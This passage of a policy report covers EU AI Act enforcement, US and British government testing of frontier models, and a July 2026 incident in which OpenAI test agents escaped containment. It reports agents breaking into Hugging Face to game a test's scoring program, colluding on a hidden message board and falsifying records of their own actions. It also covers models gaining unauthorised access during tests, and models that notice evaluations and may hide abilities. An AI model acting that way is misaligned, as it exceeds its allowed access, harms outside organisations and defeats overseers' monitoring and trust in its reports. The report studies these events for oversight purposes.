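If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lists what the company may have to provide, including the source code, the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators'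 activity, because the company could otherwise learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider being evaluated can object to an expert but has no veto.

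If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, the Commission can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce the risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases. Withdrawal would be drastic, because every product built on the model would lose it too. It would also achieve little if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's weights.

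Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

The Commission does not have to complete one step before starting the next. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

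### The Scientific Panel and other sources of warnings

A panel of 60 outside experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Its call for applications required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to be independent of any AI provider. Most work at universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Four of the thirteen people who led the work on the Code of Practice, including Bengio, are also members and now advise on enforcing duties they helped to spell out.

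The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning, with reasons, that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. After an alert, the Commission may evaluate the model or use its other powers, but it does not have to. The panel can also request information, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

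Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts during the year before its own powers began. But the panel did not exist until ten months into that year.

The AI Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, who supports its work on testing models. He was still on the panel's published list of members in November 2026. This overlap may help the two bodies cooperate, but it also means that one of the people who can warn the AI Office about a model advises it on how to test models.

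People outside these bodies can report a problem in three ways. Anyone can complain about the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises. People who work with a provider can use a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on another company's model can report that company through a separate channel. Whistleblowers matter most for events inside a laboratory, which customers and outside researchers cannot see. The public complaint tool covers systems rather than the models inside them, so to use it, a researcher who found a dangerous ability in a model would have to connect that ability to a product.

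### The AI systems that the AI Office supervises alone

Companies that develop models also sell products built on them, such as chatbots. Article 75 of the Act determines whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises these products. The Omnibus rewrote this article (the new text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database). The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising a system if one company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. It is also solely responsible for supervising AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

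| Example | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| A tutoring app built on another company's model | National authority |
| An AI feature in a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A model developer's own software for controlling a power grid | National authority |

The last row reflects an exception for critical infrastructure. Similar exceptions cover AI in regulated products and in the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A business that only uses a chatbot stays under national supervision. If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the law, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. For now, this work mostly concerns transparency rules and banned practices, because the duties for high-risk systems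 have not begun.

Article 75a lets AI Office staff enter a company's premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. The inspections cover only premises in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their development in the United States. The AI Office can also use these powers only when it supervises AI systems. When it supervises models, the Act gives it a right to documents and to the model itself, but no right to search an office.

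The AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors, and borrow staff from national authorities that agree. If a company has broken the rules, the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff costs. Fines go into the general EU budget, so the AI Office does not profit from imposing them. The Act has no similar rule for the cost of evaluating models, so the public pays for those evaluations.

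A few systems need an outside check before sale. The provider pays a notified body directly for this check, but the Commission chooses which body does it, so the provider cannot look for a lenient one.

### Staff and evaluators

The AI Office had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is not quite comparable with the safety unit's 40, because other parts of the AI Office also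 work on these models. Even so, 40 people is a small team for reviewing safety documents from all the leading developers while also investigating incidents.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and entitles it to "adequate resources". But it sets no figure for those resources, and the funding still depends on the EU's annual budget.

Christoph says independent people able to assess frontier models are even scarcer than staff in the unit responsible for those models. The Commission needs evaluators who have not recently worked for a provider, but the Code of Practice requires providers to hire outside evaluators. Both are therefore looking for the same people, and each contract with a provider makes an evaluator less suitable for the Commission. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the Scientific Panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic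 before release. If the Commission applied its independence criteria very strictly, it could lose many of the people with the most relevant experience. Longer public contracts would help by letting evaluators turn down work from companies.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and two other groups make a related criticism, that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its model performed in tests. This request is reasonable because the threshold for systemic risk depends on a number that the provider calculates, and checking it requires records and expertise that the AI Office may not have.

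### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. It asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did not name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

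In October the inquiry turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

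The Scientific Panel discussed loss of control at a special meeting on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel's involvement is an early sign that the AI Office can use academic expertise in an ongoing case.

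Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. A fine may be a long way off, since Christoph points out that the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year.

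Some lawyers dispute that the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and they argue that both incidents happened during testing. Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The Act's wording partly supports both sides. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real computers. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument under the duties for models with systemic risk, which require providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If a company's risk assessment for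 a model on the market ignored the danger of an escape during testing, the Commission could treat that omission as the breach. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

This argument is weaker for a model that a company never releases, because the duties fall on providers that put models on the market. Exempting unreleased models would leave a serious gap, since a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before any customer sees it. OpenAI could also argue that a fine for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face would be retroactive, because the break-in happened in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that either company's risk assessment was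 still inadequate after 2 August.

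## Government testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain

The national governments of the United States and Britain test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither government has the legal power to compel a company to let it examine a model.

Two public institutes test frontier models for the British and American governments. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Its American counterpart, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on fees from the companies whose models it tests. But both need those companies for early access, and a developer that dislikes its results can withhold its next model.

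### From agreement to release

Government testing starts with an agreement between an agency and a developer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for publishing the test results. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to provide unreleased models too, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently renegotiated their terms. In Britain, AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary and has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

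The company then gives the testers access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a test with them on may not show what the model could do for someone who got round them.

Government testers measure what a model can do at its most capable, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They check how well its safeguards hold by searching for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round its safety rules. AISI also studies whether models misbehave when they have the chance, for example by sabotaging research on AI safety. Governments can bring knowledge to this work that companies and universities lack. According to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, experts from the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work closely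 with AISI.

Next, the testers tell the company what they found so that it can fix the faults. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has said that its work with NIST produced insights about two new vulnerabilities. The company may also summarise the results in its system card, a document that developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, and neither institute can delay the release or order the company to fix faults.

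### A joint evaluation of a Chinese model

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July, so the testers did not need early access. They published their findings a week after the release, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for letting anyone download the model's weights.

The institutes used two main tests to compare K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks with that of other models (CAISI, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench, which contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

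K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 percent. In June, GLM-5.2 had been the best at hacking among open-weight models, which anyone can download. But K3 did not reach the final stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in an average of 20.

The second test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

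Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With one success in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1 percent to about 44 percent. The exploit tasks are better evidence of a gap, because a difference of twenty successes to none is very unlikely to be due to chance.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so it does not appear to have been at a disadvantage against the American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. The simulated network was a bigger limitation because it had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The tests did not establish that it could break into a well-defended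 organisation such as a bank.

Neither government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, but the evaluation was still useful as a warning to network defenders. Anyone who could run K3 would soon be able to carry out an attack that only a few closed models had been able to complete. In a separate study that summer, AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

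### The American centre

The US centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two published a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, because President Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

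The centre's current duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre therefore represents the interests of an industry whose products it tests, and a damaging finding about an American model could make it harder for the centre to oppose foreign regulation.

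CAISI's budget is small. Congress provides $10 million a year, and a $10 million government loan spread over two years brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In late June a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license outside auditors.

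The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes later assessments of Chinese models and new guidance on testing. It includes no assessments of American models after June, although Americans use American models most. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

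The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The story relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

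Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. Publishing the centre's reports would make the critics' fear easier to test, because outside experts could check the findings against the methods and AISI's results for the same models.

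### How AISI compares

AISI has a much larger budget than the US centre. The Associated Press puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer says AISI has almost six times the American total of about $15 million, or a little under $90 million.

| | US centre | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
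| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times the US centre's |
| Model findings published since June 2026 | Chinese models | American and Chinese models |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Links to government | Part of the Commerce Department; reported informal line to the White House | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister; works with the National Cyber Security Centre |

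The difference in output is harder to measure, because an assessment might take a few days or several months. The US centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, while AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

Britain's AISI has published much more about American models, and is now the main source of government assessments of the leading ones. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

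AISI also appears to have more influence on developers. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the US centre. This is only suggestive, because companies choose what to put in a system card, and the US centre may have given them findings they did not publish.

Some evidence suggests that models have become harder to misuse since AISI began testing them. The British government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works against a model's safety rules in general, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But developers also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so the figure does not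 show how much AISI contributed. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system to some extent.

Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had given them internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. By publishing what happened and how it responded, AISI gave other laboratories a chance to avoid the same mistake. The incident also shows that a public tester needs outside scrutiny as much as a company does.

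### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave security agencies the main role in testing models for hacking ability. A broader version had been ready for signature on 21 May, but he postponed it, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

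*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

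If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of electricity companies on 31 October so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their systems, the government could have access from 1 October. The 30 days might end weeks or months before the developer releases the model to the public.

The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. A developer does not breach the order if it declines to take part, or if it releases its model even though the tests worry the government. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money.

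It covers only hacking ability, so tests for help with biological and chemical weapons remain with the US centre. The order requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but does not name the centre.

According to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. It did not publish the framework. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to hand over key documents. Outsiders therefore do not know where the NSA has set the threshold or exactly what developers agree to when they join.

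The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the laboratories that MIT and Carnegie Mellon University run for the government. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and outsiders cannot tell why one company gets it and another does not.

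The research centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds several of them. The centres could still find technical errors, but they might hesitate to criticise an agency that belongs to their main customer.

There are good security reasons to classify the test questions and technical results. The tests might reveal weaknesses that only the NSA knows about, and developers who saw the questions could train their models on them. The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive details about models, gathered in federal systems, could attract hackers. These reasons do not explain why the public cannot see the terms of the voluntary agreement or the number of models tested. The federation's proposal would keep the tests classified while letting someone outside the NSA check them.

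### Who decides on a release

Although the order rules out licences, the administration has blocked models by other means. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to suspend access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The US centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the model went offline. However, Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Some of them later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

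Developers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate with tests that are officially voluntary. But they cannot tell what result would satisfy the government, or whether a good result would protect them from a block. Published criteria would help both developers and the public.

Developers still make most decisions not to release a model. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

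Giving up a planned release is expensive, so the case is good evidence that internal tests can change what a company does. It does not show how often this happens, because outsiders rarely hear about models that barely passed. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and another developer with a lower standard could have released a similar model. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

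### Models that notice they are being tested

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes both company and government tests less reliable. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real work, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. It might also do something harmful because it treats the situation as a game with no real victims.

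AISI treats the problem as an important limitation of its work. Its December 2026 study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, included a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Other measurements give lower figures because they count different things. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test as a test in 80 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the previous model. Opus 4.6 disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. A tester who read only the model's output would therefore have missed most cases.

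Anthropic uses a stricter measure, looking for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share of test transcripts with such signs rose from 32 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, and criticises Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would most need to know the size of that change, because a model that suspects a test but acts the same way poses little problem for the tester.

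One remedy is to make tests more realistic, but that is difficult. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, researchers put an AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers can also compare how a model behaves when it does and does not appear to suspect a test, or examine its internal workings, as Anthropic does. Examining a model's internal workings requires much deeper access than sending it questions, and under voluntary agreements the company decides whether to allow it.

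## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and its investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which can take many steps without a person's help, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Hundreds of agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, though nobody had told them to attack it. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product, but the test version ran without its usual safeguards. The other, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage.

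The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No one was injured and the financial loss appears to have been small, so the incident mattered mainly as a warning. Most laws on reporting AI incidents cover harm that has already happened and deal poorly with warnings.

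### Who found out, and when

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its agents were responsible. OpenAI described several earlier signs of trouble in its technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
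| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were involved |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents interfering with its own systems |
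| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face had detected the attack and begun repairs before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. The alert the day before had not concerned Hugging Face. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

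Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its agents had also used four accounts on other online services during the attack, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services.

On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI published its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report the less technical of the two and noted that it left out the exact instructions given to the agents.

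### METR's investigation

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two, but OpenAI asked them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

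METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents joined even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also practised falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

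METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They wanted to trick the scoring program into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had first written, in July, that the agents were after the solutions to the test, but METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation's scope. It limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing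 important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It needed this access because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The investigators could not question the research prototype because OpenAI had shut it down. They also could not search OpenAI's records themselves and had to ask for each dataset. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board.

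METR's investigation had some independence, since it contradicted OpenAI on the motive. But METR could not examine why OpenAI allowed testing to continue after the June alert, or why testing resumed on 7 July. Those decisions matter most in judging whether the company was careless, and the public account of them comes from OpenAI. METR did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to check it.

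METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it wrote that the fear of discouraging future invitations had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Since the incident, METR has called on companies to keep systematic records of such events and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers in charge, according to The Decoder. A company with no legal duty to do this could still decline.

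Air accident investigators do not need a company's invitation to investigate. In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The board is independent of the aviation regulator and can take custody of the wreckage and issue subpoenas. The airline and the manufacturer supply technical experts, much as OpenAI's researchers helped METR, but the board sets the scope and writes the conclusions. It cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, so it must persuade the regulator to act on its recommendations. People suing for damages cannot use its final report as evidence, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. A similar board for AI would also need a rule on preserving evidence. Unlike an aircraft's flight recorder, which is built to survive a crash, the records of an AI incident are stored on the company's computers,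 where the agents under investigation may be able to alter them.

### Why state law did not clearly require a report

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that develop frontier models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers.

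Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the law's four categories, which are roughly as follows:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
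- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three categories did not apply, because no one was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the fourth might not apply either. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not exclude the incident. But it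 was hard to say that a break-in with limited damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California officials reached the same conclusion. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of falsified records sixteen days later. That evidence strengthens the case that the agents acted deceptively, although their main target was the scoring program. It does not establish whether the incident posed a catastrophic risk. A company should not have to settle such questions before it reports an incident, because officials need the report to answer them.

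New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same gap. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators replaced this threshold with California's definition, which can cover some events before anyone is harmed, but only through the same narrow deception category. New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition.

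Arnold and Llerena point out that even when state laws require a report, they require little more than a date and a short summary. California's *SB 53* also exempts the reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep security details and trade secrets confidential, but the exemption prevents outside researchers from using the reports to look for patterns.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected dangerous ability or a failure of safeguards, even if no one was harmed. A company busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. Agencies would get the power to investigate and to update the list of reportable events. These rules would produce more reports, many of them about minor events, so Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine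 and anonymise some of them. In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Safety frameworks could fill part of this gap if companies committed to independent checks, but few had done so by December 2025. That month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

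Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own auditors check whether it follows its rules. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development but didn't specify who would decide, so an outsider can hardly tell whether they have kept such promises.

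The AI industry is young compared with nuclear power, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could do much better without inventing anything new. The scores measure written commitments, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework suggests. The frameworks may have improved since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

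Under SB 53, California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Minimum requirements for a framework's content, including who checks compliance, would reduce this incentive to be vague.

### California's lawsuit

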